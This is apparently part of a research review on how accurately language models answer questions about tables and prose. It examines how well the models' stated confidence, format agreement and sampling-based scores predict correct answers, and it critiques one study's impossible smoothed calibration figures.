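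As the prompt grew with half its text still relevant, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.5% to 37.5%. When the relevant part stayed at 2,000 tokens and only the irrelevant text grew, the score fell less, to 52.0%. The number of facts the model had to combine therefore mattered more than prompt length. Questions about a maximum or minimum were easier and suffered less from length, while accuracy on questions that aggregate many values dropped noticeably. Maekawa and colleagues did not run the same questions on the original tables, so their results cannot show which form is better, only that the difficulty remains when the tables are rewritten as prose.

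Adding prose to a table doesn't help much either. In *TableMaster*, Cao and Liu (2025) gave models a table and a prose description of it, which raised accuracy slightly, by 1.5% for weaker models. In the same study, models reasoning in words answered 72.4% of questions correctly when no calculation was needed, and their accuracy was 20.1% lower when the question required calculation. *Exploring the Impact of Table-to-Text Methods on Augmenting LLM-based Question Answering* (2024) compares four ways of preparing tables for question answering over mixed collections of tables and text. In systems that retrieve passages and add them to the prompt, Markdown tables and prose written by a language model both worked well.

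### Tables against free-standing prose

In *Better Think with Tables*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2024) compared tables with self-contained prose. Their data describe 100 footballers, 100 films and 100 people from AI-generated texts. For the footballers and films, they turned a table into sentences with exactly the same information. For the people, they extracted a table from the texts and deleted sentences that contained anything not in the table. Each request combined two conditions, such as being Argentine and left-footed.

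The table shows averages over eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. A model's F1 score falls if the model misses matching entries or includes wrong ones.

| Request | Measure | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find matching entries | F1, % | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| Delete matching entries | F1, % | 33.3 | 39.0 |
| Update matching entries | F1, % | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Find an extreme value | Accuracy, % | 24.8 | 26.0 |
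| Sum | Accuracy, % | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Count | Average error (lower is better) | 6.42 | 5.52 |

Oh and colleagues summarise these results as an average relative gain of 40.29% for tables, but the average difference in scores is only 5.34 points. Update requests raise the relative figure a lot because their score more than doubled from a very low starting point. About half of that improvement came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which went from 21.9% to 70.4%. The relative gains for the other five kinds of request were between about 5% and 17%.

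Some of the advantage of tables comes from their regularity rather than their grid layout. The researchers also described the footballers in sentences that all followed one template. Models added up values correctly 13.9% of the time from varied prose, 16.5% from template sentences and 15.6% from a table. They also did slightly better with template sentences on extreme values, but did best with tables on finding, deleting, updating and counting.

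The choice of model mattered far more than how the facts were presented. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, summed the footballers' figures correctly from varied prose 81.7% and 82.5% of the time. Telling them to convert the prose into a table internally before answering improved 8 of 12 scores, mostly by small amounts, but made both slightly worse at sums.

More recent models rarely make mistakes on simple lookups in any format, at least until the prompt becomes very long. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated facts about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. A program wrote the facts as Markdown with headings and bullets, as plain lines, as prose and as tables, in lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Models should do worst on prose if any visible structure helps, and best on tables if tables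 in particular help.

Neither prediction held. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered 98 to 100% of the lookups correctly in every format. Large differences appeared only near the limits of what a model could handle. The clearest cases, in percent, were:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown bullets | Plain lines | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
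| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |

Each percentage is based on 60 answers, so the gap between prose and table for Claude Sonnet 5 at 256,000 tokens is two answers. The gap is larger at 512,000 tokens. Three quarters of the model's wrong answers from Markdown at that length were refusals for lack of information, and Eliav attributes part of the advantage of tables and plain lines to fewer refusals.

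The models also never invented a fact in 5,760 answers to questions about details that the text did not contain. Near their length limits, this may only reflect a general reluctance to answer. When a question contained a false statement about a fact in the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to answer at 2,000 tokens but refused 89.6% of the time at 128,000. But at 2,000 tokens, four of the five models refused fewer than 4% of such questions, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain why the models invented nothing at that length. All of these questions concern single facts, so the result is weak evidence about wrong sums or counts.

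Unlike the usual kind, each table in this experiment covers a single fictional entity, with one column for attributes and one for values, so a model never has to search a large grid. This layout also explains why Eliav's tables are longer than prose, while Oh and colleagues found that tables mostly needed the fewest tokens. A grid names each column only once, but Eliav's tables repeat the attribute names for every entity. They take 37% more tokens than plain lines, and prose takes 22% more.

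None of these experiments supports the idea that models generally answer more accurately from prose than from a table with the same content. If models score lower on table benchmarks than on text benchmarks, this is more likely because questions about tables tend to involve more values and calculation.

### When a table and a text disagree

A model may read a table correctly and still give it less weight than prose. This matters for annual reports and other documents that give a figure in both forms. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models two pieces of evidence that supported contradictory claims, for example about which office a politician holds. Each piece was text, a table, a Wikipedia-style infobox or a knowledge graph, which lists facts as subject, relation and object. They used only claims that a model could not produce from memory in 16 attempts and randomised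 the order of the evidence.

In one test, a text and a table disagreed on one claim but otherwise contained nearly identical information. Among answers that took one side, the models followed the table 39.8% of the time on average. All ten models favored the text, although Gemma 2 27B was close to even. They followed the other structured formats less often against text, at 33.6% for knowledge graphs and 23.5% for infoboxes. Adding rows made models more likely to follow a table, and replacing some of its separators with random characters made them less likely to, even though the facts stayed the same.

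The models also rarely pointed out the contradiction. Between 3% and 24% of answers mentioned both claims when the two pieces of evidence had different formats, compared with 11% to 44% when both were plain text. If a report gives two different values for the same figure, a user who asks about it may therefore get one value with no sign that the other exists. The models in this study were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters apart from GPT-4o-mini, whose size is not public. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were no better at mentioning both claims.

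Attention does not explain which source a model's answer follows. Oh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B attended about twice as much to a table as to the equivalent sentences, and they suggest that this is why tables improved its answers. But when Liu and colleagues measured attention in three smaller models, 82% of the answers that gave only one source's claim favoured the source that had received less attention. Forcing the models to divide their attention equally between the sources made them mention both claims more often, but had little effect on which claim they gave when they gave only one.

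## How sure models say they are about answers from tables

A low confidence score may be a user's only warning that a model has misread a table. Voss tested whether models give low scores in such cases when asked how sure they are, and whether other ways of scoring confidence work better.

### Stated confidence in five models

The experiments used 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions and 836 from TableBench. Models were prompted to give their answer first, then their confidence and then a brief explanation, so unless a model reasoned internally first, it gave its answer and confidence before writing out any working. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the reference answer.

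The results on WikiTableQuestions were:

| Model | Accuracy, % | Average stated confidence, % | Gap, points | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 99.5 | 23.4 | 0.234 | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 98.5 | 29.2 | 0.292 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0 | 98.5 | 29.6 | 0.302 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6 | 95.5 | 29.9 | 0.300 | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 88.9 | 23.5 | 0.235 | 0.812 |

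All five models were overconfident, by 23 to 30 points. The ECE in each row is almost the same as the gap between confidence and accuracy, which happens only if the model was overconfident at nearly every level of confidence it used.

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. Its confidence averaged 99.5%, so at most a tenth of its answers can have had a confidence of 95% or lower. Since it got about 24% of the questions wrong, more than half of its wrong answers had a confidence above 95%.

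Unlike the other four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave lower confidence scores to many of its wrong answers, and its AUROC of 0.812 was far above theirs. Voss suggests that Google's training on human feedback may be the reason, but did not test this.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Voss lists 2,000 questions for GPT-4o, but a breakdown of the same answers adds up to 495, so the row probably covers about 500. That is still enough to establish a gap of more than 20 points. Gemini's gap may be partly due to grading. A rough automatic classification attributed 174 of its errors to the format of the answer. If all of those answers were right in substance, its accuracy would be about 74% and its gap about 15 points. The same model scored 74 to 75% in two other runs, which used different prompts or table formats.

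WikiTableQuestions dates from 2015, and the models have almost certainly seen it in training. Voss argues that the measurements therefore understate the models' overconfidence. But familiarity with the questions could raise confidence as well as accuracy, so it could widen or narrow the gap between them.

TableBench is from 2025, which reduces this problem. The models did much worse on it:

| Model | Accuracy, % | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence, at most, % |
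|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 0.594 | 0.723 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 0.607 | 0.675 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.0 | 0.586 | 0.697 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.7 | 0.640 | 0.747 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 | 0.316 | 0.756 | 68.7 |

Voss does not give the models' average confidence on TableBench. The last column shows the highest it could be, which is the accuracy plus the ECE, because the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can never exceed its ECE. If the models were overconfident in every bin on TableBench too, these upper limits are the actual averages. In that case, GPT-4o's confidence fell by 4 points between the two benchmarks while its accuracy fell by 40. Gemini's confidence fell by about 20 points and its accuracy by 28.

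Stated confidence was much too high on the hard questions, but it still carried some information about which answers were wrong. For every model except Gemini, AUROC was higher on TableBench than on WikiTableQuestions. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) reports a similar result on questions about company filings, using only two levels, confident and not confident. Two models were right 70% and 75% of the time when confident, and 38% and 55% otherwise.

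### Asking with the table in four formats

Voss turns models' sensitivity to table format into a confidence score called multi-format agreement. A program writes the same table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, and the model answers the question once with each version, with the randomness of its sampling turned down to zero. The most common answer becomes the final answer, and its share of the votes is the confidence:

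$$c = \frac{1}{K}\,\max_a \,\bigl|\{k : a_k = a\}\bigr|,$$

where $a_k$ is the answer from format $k$ and $K$ is the number of formats. If the shop's `orders` table yields total sales of 150 in Markdown, HTML and JSON but 100 in CSV, the answer is 150 and the confidence is 0.75. Unlike self-consistency, this method varies the prompt and not the sampling.

On WikiTableQuestions, format agreement cut the expected calibration error by 45 to 63%, to between 0.088 and 0.169. Most of the remaining overconfidence was moderate. GPT-4o's average agreement was 89.7%, while its accuracy was 79.2%. Gemini's average agreement was slightly below its accuracy.

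The next table compares the AUROC of all five confidence scores. A dash means there is no result. Voss used the same five samples per question for both self-consistency and semantic entropy.

| Benchmark and model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Format agreement | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions: GPT-4o | 0.522 | – | 0.782 | – | – |
| WikiTableQuestions: DeepSeek-V3 | 0.543 | – | 0.753 | – | – |
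| WikiTableQuestions: Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| WikiTableQuestions: GPT-4o-mini | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.735 | – | – |
| WikiTableQuestions: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.812 | 0.507 | 0.776 | – | – |
| TableBench: GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.768 | – | – | – |
| TableBench: DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.852 | – | – |
| TableBench: Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.854 | 0.858 |
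| TableBench: GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| TableBench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Confidence scores based on comparing several answers are mostly better at separating right answers from wrong ones than scores based on a model's judgment of its own answer. Voss summarises the difference as an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.76 for self-judgment and 0.78 to 0.86 for comparison. The range for comparison applies only to TableBench. On WikiTableQuestions, the comparison methods scored between about 0.74 and 0.78, and Gemini's stated confidence (0.812) beat its format agreement (0.776).

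Gemini's P(True) scored 0.423 on TableBench, which is worse than guessing, because the model's self-assessment was more often higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Voss used the looser version of P(True). The original version, which is based on token probabilities, may do better on tables, as a study of financial questions discussed below suggests.

Sampling beat format agreement on TableBench for all three models with results for both methods, clearly for Llama and GPT-4o-mini but by only 0.02 for Gemini. On WikiTableQuestions, the difference between the two methods for Llama was not statistically significant. Format agreement needs four calls to the model and sampling needed five, which Voss counts as a 20% saving. But the number of samples was a choice, and sampling four times instead would remove the saving.

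The comparison also mixes the quality of the confidence score with the quality of the answers, because each method produces its own answers. Llama got 80.4% of WikiTableQuestions right with a majority vote over five samples, compared with 69.6% with a vote across formats. This helps explain why self-consistency works better for choosing which questions to answer. If Llama answers only the questions with the highest self-consistency, it can answer about 73% of all questions at 90% accuracy. With format agreement, it can answer 66% at only about 80% accuracy.

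A weighted average of format agreement, self-consistency and semantic entropy raised Llama's AUROC on WikiTableQuestions to 0.819, compared with 0.742 for the best single method on the same test questions. But the combination uses nine calls per question, so some of the gain may come simply from having more answers to compare.

### Wrong answers on which every run agrees

Format agreement works because models are more consistent when they are right. In Voss's experiments, accuracy was above 85% when all four formats gave the same answer and below 40% when fewer than three did. But format agreement, like repeated sampling, can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. This is a bigger problem on hard questions. GPT-4o-mini's format agreement had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.371 on TableBench, where only 27% of its answers were right.

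Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common such errors are on financial questions from two benchmarks, FinQA and TAT-QA. Each question required a model to find values in a table with accompanying text, and usually to calculate with them. Three small open models wrote out their reasoning, gave a main answer and then answered the question eight more times with some randomness. The main answer counted as confident only if all eight repeats matched it.

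On FinQA, 15 to 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The models differed a lot in how much of their total error this covered:

| Model | Unanimous and right, % | Unanimous and wrong, % | Not unanimous and right, % | Not unanimous and wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 19 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three, but nearly two thirds of its wrong answers were unanimous. A filter that sent only disagreements to a human reviewer would miss all of those errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same filter would catch most errors, but it would send the reviewer almost two thirds of all answers. Some of the unanimous answers graded as wrong may be correct, since Wang estimates that the automatic grading mislabels 4 to 6% of answers.

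Wang also tested scores that need only one generated answer. P(True), calculated from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 over all answers. Among FinQA's unanimous answers, the best of these scores reached only 0.55 to 0.63. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, did better, with 0.68 to 0.77.

A probe trained on an untrained network's activations still reached about 0.63 in a smaller pilot, so surface features of the text account for part of that performance. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers. When Wang trained a probe on one of the two benchmarks and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by between 0.07 and 0.16.

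### A calibration error that is too large to be possible

The main result in Voss's abstract is a smoothed ECE of 0.35 to 0.64 for stated confidence on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for textual question answering. The binned ECE for the same WikiTableQuestions answers is much lower, at 0.234 to 0.302. At least four of the five smoothed values for WikiTableQuestions cannot be correct.

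The measure comes from Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*. Let $c$ be the confidence of an answer, let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\mu(c)$ be the accuracy among answers with confidence $c$. Without any bins, the ECE is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mu(c) - c\bigr|.$$

The smoothed version replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma(t,c)$, which spreads each answer over nearby confidence levels $t$:

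$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[K_\sigma(t,c)\,(y-c)\bigr]\Bigr|\,dt.$$

Błasiok and Nakkiran set the width $\sigma$ to the one value at which the smoothed error equals $\sigma$.

Smoothing can't increase the error. It averages the differences between accuracy and confidence over neighbouring confidence levels before taking their absolute value, so differences in opposite directions partly cancel. The weights for each answer add up to one, so smoothing spreads that answer's difference across levels without enlarging it. Błasiok and Nakkiran state that $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma \le \mathrm{ECE}$ at any width.

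The ECE itself has an upper limit that depends only on a model's accuracy and average confidence. At any confidence level, the distance between $\mu(c)$ and $c$ is at most the distance from $\mu(c)$ up to 1 plus the distance from 1 back down to $c$:

$$\bigl|\mu(c)-c\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl(1-\mu(c)\bigr) + (1-c).$$

Averaging over all answers turns $\mu(c)$ into the accuracy $A$ and $c$ into the average confidence $C$:

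$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; (1-A) + (1-C) \;=\; (C-A) + 2(1-C).$$

The right-hand side is the overconfidence gap plus twice the amount by which average confidence falls short of 100%. If a model always reports nearly 100% confidence, its ECE must be almost equal to the gap. For GPT-4o, the limit is $0.238 + 0.005 = 0.243$, but the reported smoothed ECE is 0.345.

| Model | Upper limit on ECE | Reported smoothed ECE | Binned ECE |
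|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.345 | 0.234 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.322 | 0.404 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 | 0.401 | 0.302 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.389 | 0.638 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.456 | 0.400 | 0.235 |

Four of the five smoothed values break the limit. Chance can't explain this, because both inequalities hold exactly for any set of answers, however small. Only Gemini's value is possible, because its lower average confidence makes the limit looser.

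The smoothed values for format agreement have the same problem. With four formats, the score can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and each has its own bin. The binned ECE is therefore exact, and the smoothed one should be no higher. But Voss reports 0.088 with bins and 0.154 with smoothing for Gemini, and the smoothed value is also higher for the other three models in that comparison. The fault therefore seems to be in the smoothing calculation, not in one model's data. Voss shares the code only on request, so readers can't easily check the calculation.

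The accuracy, average confidence, gap and binned ECE are consistent with one another, and they support a finding of large overconfidence on tables even without the smoothed figures. The reliable ECE values for stated confidence range from 0.23 to 0.30 on WikiTableQuestions and from 0.32 to 0.64 on TableBench. GPT-4o-mini's binned ECE of 0.640 on TableBench is possible because the model got 73% of those questions wrong. It is a separate figure from the model's impossible 0.638 on WikiTableQuestions, and the two are close only by coincidence.

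### Correcting confidence with facts about the table

Ordinary recalibration adjusts all answers with the same score in the same way, but information about the question can help distinguish them. A model that reports 95% confidence is probably more reliable on a lookup in a five-row table than on a sum over 500 rows.

Voss builds this into Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past results. The extended version predicts

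$$P(\text{right} \mid c, \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 c \,+\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} \,+\, b)}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ describes the table and the question: the number of rows and columns, the types of data in the columns, the length of the question, and words that signal an operation such as a count. The weights $w_0$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from 1,000 of Llama's graded answers, and another 1,000 serve as the test.

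Adding only table size raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.588, and adding only question complexity raised it to 0.596. Column types made almost no difference. More rows and more operation words lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer, which fits the errors other researchers found on long tables and calculations.

Llama's confidence is nearly constant, so it contributes little to this result. The corrected score mainly predicts which questions are hard for the model. It needs no extra calls once someone has collected graded answers. But even with all the information included, its AUROC is 0.619, well below the 0.737 that format agreement reached for the same model.

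A clinical study also found that outside information was more useful than a model's own confidence. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to predict acute kidney injury for 300 hospital admissions. The prompt listed patient data, such as diagnoses and laboratory values, and the model had to give a yes-or-no prediction and a confidence. Unlike in table question answering, the answer was not in the data, so the model had to predict it.

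The researchers varied the prompt by adding four worked examples or hints from XGBoost, a conventional classifier trained on 8,000 other admissions. The hints listed the five features that most influenced XGBoost's prediction for the patient and whether each raised or lowered the risk.

| Prompt | Accuracy, % | Average stated confidence, % | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 49.0 | 85.6 | 0.366 |
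| With hints | 52.0 | 85.6 | 0.336 |
| With examples | 68.3 | 93.7 | 0.254 |
| With examples and hints | 75.3 | 93.9 | 0.202 |

Given only the patient data, the model did no better than chance and identified no cases of kidney injury, yet its average confidence was 85.6%. Adding examples raised both accuracy and confidence. Adding hints to the examples raised accuracy by another 7 points but barely changed confidence.

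Confidence also didn't vary with how hard individual patients were to predict. Dasula and colleagues sorted the admissions into three groups by how sure XGBoost was of its prediction. With examples in the prompt, Qwen's accuracy in the three groups was 54.3%, 73.8% and 64.8%, while its average confidence stayed between 93.4% and 94.3%. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.533.

They then trained a second classifier to predict when Qwen would be right, using XGBoost's confidence and the overlap between the features each model identified as important. This raised the AUROC to 0.710 and cut the ECE from 0.254 to 0.080. The approach only makes sense where a conventional model for the same prediction already exists, and XGBoost's accuracy of 82.3% was already higher than Qwen's.

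Dasula and colleagues conclude that stated confidence carries no information about correctness on clinical tables. However, they tested only one small model on one prediction for 300 admissions, and the model did not write out its reasoning. Gemini's AUROC of 0.812 on WikiTableQuestions shows that their conclusion does not hold for all models and tables.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Voss's test with models from 2026 and ordinary tables in text form. The models Voss tested are now well behind newer ones. On *WildTableBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images of tables, GPT-4o answered 5.7% correctly, GPT-5.2 46.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 67.9%.

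The closest later test is in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Six models had to read values from images of charts and tables, and sometimes take one further step. The 34 underlying questions produced 102 scored answers per model.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Average stated confidence, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1 | 97.9 | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1 | 89.3 | −7.8 |
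| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1 | 89.9 | −6.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1 | 93.6 | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1 | 88.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 97.8 | +13.5 |

Four of the six models were underconfident, while none of Voss's five models were. But the questions were too easy for most of the six to show much overconfidence. A model that is right 97.1% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2.9 points, even if it always reports 100% confidence. The only model that made many mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was overconfident by 13.5 points.

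Sánchez also gave models tools such as Python and asked them harder questions about folders of financial documents. Accuracy was 83 to 89% when the folder held only the relevant documents and 68 to 81% when it also held many irrelevant ones. Sánchez warns that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so high accuracy on simple charts doesn't guarantee that stated confidence will help identify wrong answers on harder material.

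Recent models differ greatly in calibration on tests without tables. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including calculations, spatial puzzles and questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from well-known texts, and it was worse calibrated than Google's older 2.5 models.

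Running code on a table may change a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compared agents with different tools and found that a code interpreter reduced overconfidence, while web search increased it. The suggested reason is that code returns a definite result or an error, whereas search results can make an agent more certain even when they are noisy. The experiment did not use table questions, so the size of the effect on tables is unknown.

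## Is overconfidence worse on tables than on text?

Voss puts the calibration error of stated confidence on tables at 1.5 to 3 times the error on text. The ratio compares five models' expected calibration error on WikiTableQuestions, 0.234 to 0.302, with a range of about 0.10 to 0.15 for textual question answering (0.234/0.15 is about 1.6, and 0.302/0.10 is about 3). But Voss did not test the five models on text, and cites *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), by Xiong, Hu and colleagues, for the textual range.

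### Where the textual baseline comes from

Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions about arithmetic, dates, counting, common sense, law and business ethics. In the simplest version, the prompt asked for an answer and the model's confidence in it, much as Voss's did. The ECE of these plain confidence statements was:

| Model | Average over eight sets | Lowest | Highest |
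|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.224 | 0.660 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.262 | 0.718 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.170 | 0.760 |
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.323 | 0.827 |

Of the 40 results behind these averages, only one falls between 0.10 and 0.15 and only one is lower, both from GPT-4. The averages for the other four models are higher than any value Voss measured on WikiTableQuestions.

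Xiong and colleagues got lower figures for GPT-4 by sampling and combining answers. For each question, GPT-4 listed its best guesses five times, with a probability for each guess. Scoring confidence by how many of the five replies agreed gave an average ECE of 0.120 over six question sets. Weighting the replies by their stated confidence gave 0.148, although the six results listed for this method average 0.115. A third method, which estimated probabilities from the order of the guesses, gave 0.069. Voss does not explain which results the range of 0.10 to 0.15 summarises, but these are the closest match.

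This comparison is uneven because the table results use confidence from a single reply, while the text results combine several replies. When both use plain stated confidence, the ECE on WikiTableQuestions is 1.3 to 1.7 times GPT-4's average on text, but lower than the average of every other model that Xiong and colleagues tested. When both combine several replies, the ranges overlap. Voss's format agreement had an ECE of 0.088 to 0.169 on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 0.069 to 0.148 for GPT-4 on text. The two studies have no model in common, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of tables.

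Stated confidence also doesn't seem to separate right answers from wrong ones any worse on tables than on text. On text, the five models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4. Voss's models scored between 0.522 and 0.812 on WikiTableQuestions.

Prompt wording can change the ECE more than tables supposedly do. On GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.310 with the plain prompt and 0.064 when told to reason step by step. With the second prompt, it gave 100% confidence for every answer and got 93.6% right, so its ECE was low only because it made few mistakes.

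### How difficulty changes calibration error

Since the ECE of a consistently overconfident model is simply its overconfidence gap, a harder test produces a higher ECE if confidence hardly varies, whatever the format of the questions. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence for every answer on three tests:

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
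| 35% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The model states its confidence in the same way on all three tests, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is twelve times higher on the hardest than on the easiest.

Voss's results on tables follow this pattern. ECE was higher on TableBench than on the easier WikiTableQuestions, by a factor of 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9 to 2.5 for the other four models. Both benchmarks use tables, so this increase can't come from switching from text to tables. Yet it is nearly as large as the increase Voss attributes to that switch.

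Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in 11 language models, following a plan registered in advance. Across six sets of questions, none of which used tables, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

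One question set, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The model guesses an American's age at death from their sex and current age, and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from official US life tables.

The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

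The researchers also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. They defined difficulty as one minus the best possible guess's probability of being correct. Because the models' guesses were close to the best possible, a slope of 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it adjusts almost fully. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and averaged 0.73 for the six chat models. It averaged 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models.

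Some of the reasoning models seem to have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded every answer with such signs, but this left few answers from those two models.

The other question sets show how much one model's overconfidence can vary on text alone. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, GPT-4o got 93.1% right with an average confidence of 79.4%, so it was underconfident by 14 points. It was overconfident by 50 points on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where it got 36.1% right with a confidence of 85.6%.

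Changing only the form of the answer can have a similar effect. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The models first answered from memory. They then chose among the right answer and three plausible wrong ones, which made the questions much easier.

| Model | Accuracy from memory, % | ECE | Accuracy with options, % | ECE |
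|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 0.450 | 73.4 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4 | 0.612 | 65.4 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 0.750 | 47.4 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8 | 0.810 | 44.0 | 0.361 |

GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of twelve, although the facts and the model stayed the same. Confidence probably changed very little, since its upper limit (accuracy plus ECE) is roughly 77 to 86% in all eight cases, while accuracy ranges from 5 to 73%.

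### Current results on textual questions

More recent tests of textual question answering show both very large and very small calibration errors. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts, 14% of which require an image. Its calibration error uses the same kind of bins as ECE but takes a root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}.$$

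Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so this measure is never lower than the ECE when both use the same bins. A calibration error of 40% on Humanity's Last Exam may therefore correspond to an ECE below 0.40.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, gave four OpenAI models this exam and the much easier GSM8K, using the same prompt and the same measure. All figures are percentages:

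| Model | Exam: accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | GSM8K: accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |

For o1, the calibration error is about twenty times larger on the exam than on GSM8K. The exam figures are only approximate, since three of the calibration errors are about two points smaller than the difference between confidence and accuracy, which should be impossible if both were calculated from the same answers.

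On the exam, o3's confidence scores had an error of 34%. When Han and colleagues replaced them with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was nearly the same, at 36%, so o3's lower error doesn't mean that its scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, o3 was underconfident, and asking it to justify its confidence cut the error from 24% to 9%, so its result also depended on the prompt.

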